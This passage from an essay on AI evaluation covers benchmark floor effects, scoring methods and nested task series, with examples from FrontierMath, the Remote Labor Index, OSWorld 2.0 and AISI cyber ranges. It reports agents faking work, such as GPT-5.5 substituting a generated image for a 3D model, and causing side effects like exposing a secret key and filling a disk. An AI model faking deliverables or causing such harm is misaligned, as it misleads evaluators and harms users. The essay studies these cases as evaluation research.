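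The best score at launch was about 5 percent, or two or three problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a later comparison, shows how unstable scores in this range are. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13 percent, in each of two runs, but only four were the same in both. The comparison also provides some reassurance that OpenAI's access to the benchmark did not inflate its model's score. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48. Across the two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen and three of the other 28.

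By May 2026 the best score was 48 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

Epoch had changed the problems in the meantime. In January it found faults in two of them, one of which had caused its grading program to reject correct answers from five model configurations. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The final figure was 42 percent. In June, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven more, leaving 43.

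The 48 and 97.6 percent therefore come from different sets of problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary source, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected problems, about ten points more than before the correction. It also reports that the ranking of models stayed much the same. If a ten-point gain is typical, the correction explains only a small part of the rise since launch.

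Errors in the official answers mattered much less when scores were low than they would have near the top, because a model that can't solve a problem fails it whether or not the official answer is right. A model that solved every problem would still have scored below 100%, and observers could easily have mistaken the remaining failures for a limit on its ability.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that are closer to a whole job than puzzles or mathematics problems are. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

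Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Humans score 100 percent by definition because the freelancer's completed work is the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief might well score lower.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5 percent, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on two, or 0.8 percent. If two equally good agents had eight successes between them, the split would be at least this uneven about 29 percent of the time, so the automation rate was only weak evidence that even the best agent was better than the worst.

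Mazeika and colleagues had expected this, and also asked evaluators to judge which of two agents' work was closer to acceptable. They converted these judgments into Elo ratings, with humans fixed at 1,000. Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so evaluators would be expected to prefer Manus about 64 percent of the time. The ratings use all the failed projects as well as the few successes. They placed ChatGPT agent third of six, although its automation rate was second from last.

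Agents tended to complete the cheap projects. Manus would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. As a measure of AI's economic effect, 2.5 percent is therefore generous.

By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI, also gave these agents much better conditions than earlier agents had. They worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. The budget rose from up to $30 per project, the original figure in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

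Some of the increase therefore comes from better tools and more money. Running Manus or Sonnet 4.5 again under the new conditions would show how much. But the model matters too, since Opus 4.8 completed about half as many projects as Fable 5 with the same set-up apart from the budget.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had calibrated on older agents with a combined automation rate of 3.3 percent. The judge was far too lenient on newer models and would have greatly overstated their progress. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are still poor at using such software.

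Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do all remote work. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the website where most of the freelancers worked, and exclude anything that involves talking to the client or working in a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also notes that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, unlike most jobs.

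### Open problems and open-ended research

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no human had solved. Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, and must stop when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

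In the first results, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. On their own, these scores are weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than any of the others. If two equally good models solve two problems between them, there is a 50% chance that one of them solved both.

Repeated attempts give much stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other models all failed both. GPT-6 Astra also solved three more problems in further attempts, some with larger budgets, but all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems failed. So its low score reflects a few problems that it can solve, two of them reliably, and many that it seems unable to solve at that level of effort.

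Requiring Lean makes the test harder in a way that has little to do with having mathematical ideas, and a model might find a proof and still score zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the solution relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI published solutions to many of them that month in a release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 solutions came from many different efforts with no common budget, so the total is not a later score on the same test. It does suggest that the 3 percent score in September depended heavily on the $300 limit and the single attempt.

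The scores so far all come from tasks with a definite end, whereas research is more open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two good papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and each paper's authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

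Two failures give almost no information about the success rate, since a system that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders also knew their own findings and may have been hard on a different approach. But the study is still useful because it shows which part of the work the agents could do and which they could not, and a developer can learn more from that than from a score of zero out of two.

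### Headroom and forecasts

Cohen's claim is too strong for these benchmarks, just as it was for the Loebner contests. Manus succeeded on six of 240 projects, which puts its true success rate between about 1 and 5 percent, so anyone who said in October 2025 that AI could do a large share of such freelance work was wrong. A low score also leaves room to measure improvement. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the two earlier ARC tests were effectively saturated by the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared, so they could not have recorded the progress of the following six months.

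A conspicuous failure can also attract effort. The ARC Prize Foundation offered $2 million in prizes for 2026, and OpenAI found the problem with the harness because the low score made its models look bad. OpenAI's staff could see from the game logs what had gone wrong, which answers part of Cohen's objection that programmers can't tell from a failed test what to fix.

But a public target also gives developers a reason to train for it. The foundation suspects that this happened with the earlier ARC tests, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the right colours for the numbers in the puzzles, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Rising scores may therefore partly reflect training on similar puzzles. This could also happen with ARC-AGI-3, although the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public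 ones.

The launch scores were no use for predicting when systems would succeed.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) | 0.5% | 62.7% | 6 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | about 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |

ARC-AGI-3 had the lowest score at launch and rose far more in six months than the Remote Labor Index did in eight. The first ARC test used puzzles that people solve in about 30 seconds, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20 percent for five years before rising quickly from 2024.

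Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its designers expected that even a system that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. But with OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

Once scores rose from near zero, they became much more useful, but not for long. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent within a few months. FrontierMath Tier 4 clearly separated strong models for less than a year before it saturated.

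### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Designers who want a test to last have a reason to leave out tasks that current models can do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the ARC test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score at launch on such a test partly results from how the designers chose the tasks.

Suppose a model can do 90 percent of the tasks in some field, and a designer builds a benchmark from the other 10 percent. The model will score zero. That score is accurate for the benchmark, but anyone who takes it as a measure of the whole field will badly underestimate the model.

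Selecting tasks that a model failed can also make the model appear to improve when it hasn't. If a model has a 30 percent chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, it will fail about 700 of them in a single run. A designer who keeps only those 700 can report a launch score of zero, but the same model will score about 30 percent on those tasks when it runs again. Testing the model afresh after choosing the tasks avoids this error.

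Faulty tasks also accumulate in a benchmark built from tasks that models fail, because every model fails them. If 30 of 1,000 tasks are impossible to pass and models fail 100 tasks, including those 30, a benchmark built from the failures will be 30 percent faulty, ten times the original share.

ARC-AGI-3's designers looked for a kind of task that AI did poorly on, and kept only games that at least two of ten people could finish. This selection makes the gap between humans, at 100 percent, and AI, at less than 1 percent, larger than the gap between an average person and AI would be.

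FrontierMath Erdős excludes problems that AI had already solved, because Bloom chose only from open ones. He estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of similar quality by August 2026. If the list had included them, AI systems would have solved 7 to 10 percent of it instead of 3 percent, though not all with the same model or budget. Epoch plans to deal with solutions that leak into training data by comparing newer models only on the problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. This would make the selection stronger, because every earlier system will have failed those problems.

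The Remote Labor Index largely avoids this problem. Its designers asked freelancers for samples of past work and filtered them for practical reasons, such as whether evaluators could open the files, not by whether AI had failed them. The best agent's score of 2.5 percent at launch in October 2025 is therefore easier to interpret than ARC-AGI-3's 0.5 percent. It estimates how much self-contained freelance work of these kinds that agent could do at the time.

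## Can finer scoring make the full task informative?

The Remote Labor Index gives an agent the same score, zero, for a project it almost finishes and one it never starts. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by keeping the task the same and changing the scoring, most obviously by giving points for partial progress. They can also try to estimate a success rate too small to observe directly, or measure something that is never zero, such as how well a program predicts text.

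### Milestones

A milestone is a checkpoint inside a long task that an evaluator can score separately. If a system has to pass n milestones in a fixed order, its chance of completing the task is

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is its chance of passing the second milestone once it has passed the first. A system with a 30 percent chance at each of four milestones completes the task 0.8 percent of the time.

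To measure these chances, the evaluator starts the system at each milestone as though it had already passed the earlier ones. If the evaluator can afford only 40 runs and the system in the example attempts the whole task each time, there is a 72 percent chance that every run fails. With ten runs from the start of each of the four milestones instead, there is an 89 percent chance that the system passes every milestone at least once, which would give the evaluator an estimate above zero. The runs would also be shorter.

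In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove that the milestone estimate never varies more than a simple count of completed tasks, provided each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would have had. The variation falls most when the difficulty is spread evenly across milestones. If three milestones are trivial and the system passes the fourth only 0.8 percent of the time, splitting the task helps very little, because the evaluator still has to wait for that rare success.

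Milestones also help with Cohen's complaint that a failed test doesn't show the programmer what to fix. If one system always fails at the first milestone and another always fails at the last, both have a completion rate of zero but need very different work.

### Expert best-of-N

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Even a small chance of success at a dangerous task matters, so zero successes in a few dozen attempts is not enough reassurance.

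They also used a method called expert best-of-N for tasks on which a model failed even with milestones. At each step, the model proposes N possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them by how probable the model considered them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. If the expert picks option i, the help costs

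log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

The first option costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the third about 3.6. Converting the bits back into a probability gives an estimate of how often the model would succeed alone:

P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

where k is the number of steps. The formula treats the chance that the model would have chosen option i by itself as 1/(i(i + 1)). These chances are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, and they add up to 1.

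The formula always counts the first option as a coin toss, so it halves the estimate even when a step is so easy that every proposed action would work. A model that needs no help on a ten-step task therefore gets an estimated success rate of about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", could make it look as hard as a difficult one.

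### Testing the two methods

Højmark and colleagues checked both methods on tasks that models could complete often enough for direct measurement. They chose ten tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, many of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5-turbo, attempted each task 100 times from beginning to end. They then collected 100 samples for each milestone, starting each sample from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone. For the expert method, they used three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

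The table compares the estimates for six of the tasks with how often the model actually reached the right final answer.

| Task | Actual success | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
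| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Both methods underestimated the actual success rate on all ten tasks. For the milestone method, the actual rate fell outside the 97.5 percent confidence interval on seven of them. That number dropped to one when the researchers counted a run as successful only if the model had also submitted every milestone correctly and in order. So the multiplication itself worked, and the error came mainly from runs that reached the right answer by another route.

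The expert estimates had little relation to the actual rates. On the doubling task, the model had to submit eight numbers. The method estimated a success rate of 0.4 percent, which is what eight first choices in a row would give, but the model nearly always completed the task.

Phuong and colleagues designed the methods for tasks where success is rare, but nine of these tasks had success rates of 25 percent or more. The script task is the closest match, and its milestone estimate was too low by a factor of about 30. That factor is rough because it comes from one task with three successes in 100 runs. Still, underestimates are a serious problem for safety testing because they make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

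### What 40 failures can establish

Evaluators still test agents from prepared starting points, and their statistical methods have become more careful. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one of the DeepMind results. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra had each failed ten unaided runs at each of the four milestones of the "Implement paper" task. From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues concluded that the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700.

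An evaluator who tested only the whole task would need about 10,000 failures in a row to support a similar bound. Testing milestones takes far fewer attempts because, although ten failures at one milestone are consistent with a fairly high success rate there, the product of four such rates is tiny. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the model has to pass all four.

The bound also applies to a single attempt, but someone using the model could try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the maximum number of tries that would keep the chance of completion below 1 percent, counting each attempt at a milestone as one try. Based on the same 40 failures, the limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

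The difference comes from how the risk that the agent completes the task grows with the number of tries, B. Let p be a small chance of success at each of four milestones. When a failure erases all progress, the risk is approximately Bp⁴, so doubling the tries doubles it. When the agent keeps its progress, the risk is approximately (Bp)⁴/24, so doubling the tries multiplies it by 16.

Even these limits hold only if the agent can't skip a milestone and is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared starting points. The test runs don't show whether either condition holds. An agent that reaches a milestone on its own may have notes, partial results or a better understanding of the problem that the evaluator's prepared version leaves out.

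### The 32-step range

Evaluators can avoid prepared starting points by running the full task from the beginning and measuring how far each system gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The simulation has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, so all of them would have scored zero if only completion counted. When steps were counted, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

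AISI has also used the step counts to compare models that anyone can download with older commercial ones. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither Claude model had finished the simulation by April, so completion rates would have been a poor way to compare them with the newer models.

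The averages can mislead, though. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in April, so its seven other runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6. About four fifths of the difference between the two models came from the runs that Mythos Preview finished. Steps also vary in how much work they take, so a model that completes 16 of 32 steps has not necessarily done half of a task that would take a person 20 hours.

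Step counts can also show which part of a task stopped a model. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which was meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

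The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The completion counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would split nine total successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time.

### Scores that depend on the budget

AISI lets each model use up to 100 million tokens on an attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A model can therefore score low because it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators report a curve showing how a model's score rises with the computation it uses on a task.

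In one study, six models had between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets, and could submit answers repeatedly. On benchmarks including FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget could miss much of that progress.

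Some of the extra success came in a version of the experiment where the model was told whether each submission was correct and could try again. That is realistic for a programmer with a complete set of automatic tests, but much less so for somebody writing a report. In a review of ways to measure ability, the research non-profit METR (2026) also treats scores as curves, comparing an agent's score at each level of spending with a person's. This allows a comparison even when the agent is better on a small budget and the person is better on a large one.

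### Completion and partial scores in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 long office and computer tasks. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amounts in messy receipts and bank records, and responding to an email that arrives mid-task. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The checkpoints test the final state of the computer rather than a fixed order of steps, so an agent doesn't lose points for taking a different route. This avoids one of the problems Højmark and colleagues found with milestones. The benchmark's designers had two people complete every task and looked for ways an agent might earn points without doing the work.

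*OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores. If sᵢ is the share of the points that an agent earns on task i, and N is the number of tasks, they are, as *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them out,

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent with an average partial score of 50 percent could have completed anywhere from 0 to 50 percent of the tasks. It could have completed half the tasks and done nothing on the rest, or done half of every task and completed none. The results for three models show that this matters in practice. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average partial score on the tasks the agent did not complete.

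| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score, but Opus 4.7 completes 40 percent more tasks. In a separate analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19 percent of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31 percent. GPT-5.5 therefore makes some progress on more tasks but finishes fewer. It might suit someone who plans to check and finish the work, but Opus 4.7 is the better choice for handing over a whole job.

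No fixed formula can convert between partial scores and completion rates, either. Suppose that every task has 27 checkpoints, all equally hard and independent. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95 percent of the time would have a partial score of 95 percent and complete 25 percent of tasks. At 99 percent per checkpoint, it would complete 76 percent, so a four-point gain in partial score would raise the completion rate by 51 points. Under the same assumptions, an agent with a partial score of 55 percent would almost never complete a task. Opus 4.8 has that partial score yet completes a fifth of them, so its performance must vary a great deal from task to task.

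The gap between completion scores and partial scores is wider on longer tasks. None of the models in the paper's comparison by length completed a single task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. Their average partial scores on these tasks stayed high, however, so the agents did much of the work.

Readers therefore need to know which score a developer is quoting. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives both a completion rate and a partial score, which are 21.2 and 53.3 percent for its largest model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes without a scoring rule. That score is three and a half times Opus 4.8's completion rate but only about a third higher than its partial score. OpenAI's figure also covers only the tasks that can run offline (82 in the version that *RSIAgent* uses), so the comparison would be doubtful even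 with the same scoring rule.

### When partial credit misleads

In many tasks, the easiest points come at the beginning. Suppose a task has ten milestones worth ten points each, and the first six are steps like logging in and opening the right files. Almost any working agent would score 60 percent. If a person needs five minutes for each of the first six milestones and two hours for each of the last four, that score represents about 6 percent of the work, though a reader might think the agent had done more than half.

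Weighting milestones by human working time would correct this distortion, but agents have trouble with different things than people do. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents often fail at tasks people find easy. Any set of weights is also a guess about which steps will separate good systems from bad ones, and designers usually have to make that guess before any system has reached the later steps.

Some work is worthless until somebody finishes it, so partial credit is a fair measure of usefulness only if somebody can take over where the agent stopped. An agent that fills in every field of an expense claim but never submits it might get most of the points, even though its user won't get the money. The same score on a draft report could represent several hours saved.

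An agent can also earn credit while doing harm. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret key stored in one of its files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Checkpoints that record only what the agent achieved would miss both mistakes, so *OSWorld 2.0* checks for side effects separately.

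An open conversation has no final state to inspect and no fixed order of milestones, but judges could mark each reply separately. A program with 40 percent acceptable replies would then clearly score higher than one with 20 percent, even if neither ever passed for a person. However, this scoring could reward vague replies. Many of PC Therapist's replies would have suited almost any remark, so judges who marked them one at a time might have accepted most of them.

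### Text compression as a continuous proxy

*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Matt Mahoney, 1999) proposes a test that needs no judges. A compression program predicts each character of a text from the characters before it. If it gives the actual next character a probability of p, it needs about −log₂ p bits to store that character. The score is the average number of bits per character, and lower is better.

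At 2 bits per character, the program gives the right character a typical probability of 25 percent, and at 1 bit, 50 percent. Knowing how to spell saves many bits. Knowing the capital of France saves a few more when the text mentions it, and so does following an argument well enough to predict its conclusion. A slightly better program gets a slightly better score, so weak programs don't all get the same minimum score.

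Mahoney's argument for a link with conversation is short. Suppose that a machine knows how probable every possible dialogue between people is. When somebody asks a question Q, it can choose each possible answer A with probability

P(A | Q) = P(QA) / P(Q)

where QA is the question followed by the answer. Its replies would then have the same distribution as human replies, so nobody could tell it from a person by what it wrote. Perfect prediction is therefore sufficient for winning the imitation game. It isn't necessary, because people can converse without being perfect predictors.

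Compression programs can also be compared with human performance. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon asked a person to guess a text one letter at a time, and from the number of guesses he estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The best compression programs of the late 1990s needed somewhat less than 2 bits per character.

As with perplexity, researchers could have tracked that gap for years without learning when a machine would converse. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its original size, not counting the model itself. This is about 0.66 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison with people is loose, because Shannon used only letters and spaces, and Chinchilla may have seen the same articles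 in training. But if we take it at face value, a machine had roughly matched people at prediction about three years before GPT-4.5 passed the three-party Turing test.

One reason is that most of the bits in a text have little to do with what makes a conversation convincing. A program can save many bits by learning common words and phrases. Remembering a name from ten minutes earlier saves very few, because the name may come up only once, yet a judge would notice immediately if the program forgot it.

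### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Finer scoring also matters for a dispute about how language models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them.

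Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring could create the jump. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so the score can hide steady improvement, as it can on a task with many steps. When they rescored the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many changes each answer needed to be correct, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Testing on more questions also showed that the smaller models got some sums right. More than 92 percent of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

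In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu and colleagues kept the strict scoring but let a model try each problem until it succeeded. This can reveal a success rate of 1 in 100,000, which would appear as zero on an ordinary test. On programming problems, they used small models' success rates to predict a larger model's score before training it, and the prediction was almost exactly right. But they also found a task on which performance improved faster and faster as models grew, and the usual formula for such trends couldn't fit it. So some of the apparent suddenness remained after they removed the floor effect.

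The method needs an almost perfect checker, because false passes would outnumber real ones at a success rate that low. Automatic checking is easy for programs and sums but difficult for conversations and freelance projects.

Later work also suggests that the scoring explanation is incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level and then rose, even with continuous scores. Wei objected to the scoring explanation on practical grounds, because a nearly correct answer to a sum is still wrong.

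Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in the pass rate doesn't prove a jump in ability. But a smooth score is useful only to the extent that it tracks the ability in question. A model that has learned how long an answer should be, and perhaps its first digit, will need fewer corrections than one that writes random text, even though neither can multiply. The smooth curve may therefore reflect better formatting at first and better arithmetic later, without showing when the change happens.

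The distinction still matters for current tests. Late in 2026, AISI tried a harder simulation called Zero Energy, for which it had planted no route in advance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released that year would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had given both Astra models more access than AISI intended. These counts can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck near the start or failed at the last obstacle.

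## What is the argument for a nested series of broader tasks?

In a nested series, the organisers vary how much of the task they set, and the scoring can be as simple as pass or fail. Milestones and partial credit instead keep the full task and change the scoring.

### A formal definition

In a nested series T₁ ⊂ T₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Tₙ, each level is a set of situations, and the last level is U, the set of all situations that can come up in the full task. Each situation x has a weight w(x) greater than zero, as in the measure of breadth from the first section, and a system succeeds in it with probability p(x). The system's score at level k is the weighted average over the situations in Tₖ:

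Sₖ = Σ w(x)p(x) / Σ w(x)

The breadth of level k, written bₖ, is the total weight of Tₖ divided by the total weight of U. It grows with each level and reaches 1 at the last.

Most series of AI tests are not nested. When AI overtakes people on a benchmark, researchers tend to replace it with one on which people are still ahead (Hernández-Orallo, 2020). A system may then do well on the new benchmark and badly on the old one, and nobody will notice if researchers have stopped running the old one. A nested series can reveal this failure because it keeps the old situations in the test.

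Widening a task means adding new kinds of situations. Test designers can also make each item harder, for example by giving a chess program stronger opponents, or longer, as in the tests used to measure time horizons. A system can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Franz (2015) points out in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* that typical AI programs of his time solved complex problems of very few kinds. People solve an enormous variety of fairly simple problems but find it very hard to search ten moves ahead in chess.

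Other researchers also separate breadth from skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues call versatility and proficiency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality in 2025, because an earlier scheme had recognised only "narrow" and "general" systems. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes them, the levels include mastery of one family of tasks, such as board games, then of most domains of human thought, and finally of all of them. These levels get broader but are not strictly nested, because two systems can reach the "most domains" level by mastering different majorities of domains.

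### The argument in four premises

Progress on separate tasks can leave the question of breadth open. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observed that AI had made impressive progress on one task after another, yet none of the usual ways of testing could show whether current systems were more intelligent than older ones. A nested series is meant to fill that gap, and the case for it has four premises:

1. A test tells evaluators most about systems that succeed some of the time, because items that nearly everyone fails or passes carry little information.
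2. If the levels run from very narrow to unrestricted, every system will have an intermediate score on at least one of them.
3. A system whose competence stays narrow will lose score as the task widens.
4. The last level is the full task, so a system that moves up the series gets closer to the real goal.

If all four hold, a nested series can show which of two failing systems is ahead, and can keep doing so as systems improve.

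### Two conversation programs

Suppose judges test two programs, A and B, in conversations limited to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 topics, and then in conversations on any topic. The percentages in this invented example are the programs' true success rates. The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula to estimate how many conversations each program needs for a reliable comparison.

| Topics | A | B | Conversations per program |
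|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 60 |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 100 | 3% | 25% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% | 180 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | none would be enough |

The two programs tie on the full task, and A scores higher on the one-topic test. B scores higher at every level in between, and testing on 100 topics takes the least work to find this out.

The scores also show where each program's competence ends. If all topics count equally, A's 20 percent on ten topics equals full marks on 2 topics. Its 3 percent on 100 topics equals full marks on 3, as does its 0.3 percent on 1,000, so A gained nothing from the 900 topics added last. B's total rises from 4 topics to 25 and then to 50 across the same three sets.

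The zeros on the full task could also be very small success rates rounded to zero. If the full task had 100,000 topics and neither program could discuss anything beyond the first 1,000, A would succeed 0.003 percent of the time and B 0.05 percent. Judges would need about 19,000 conversations with each program to detect the difference.

A is still the better choice for somebody who only needs the first topic. A summary of the whole series can favour either program, depending on the success threshold. If the organisers report the widest level at which a program succeeds at least 20 percent of the time, A reaches 10 topics and B reaches 100. If they require 50 percent, A reaches the first level and B reaches none. The organisers should therefore fix the threshold before they see the results, or publish all the scores.

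Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, expects comparisons of this kind to produce only a partial order, even between versions of the same system. Some pairs have no clear winner because the result depends on the tasks. A and B are one such pair if the first topic matters to somebody.

### Gaps in the series

A nested series does not guarantee an intermediate score. If the organisers had tested A only on 1 topic and 1,000 topics, its scores would have been 70 percent and 0.3 percent. Adding more levels solves this problem but requires more testing.

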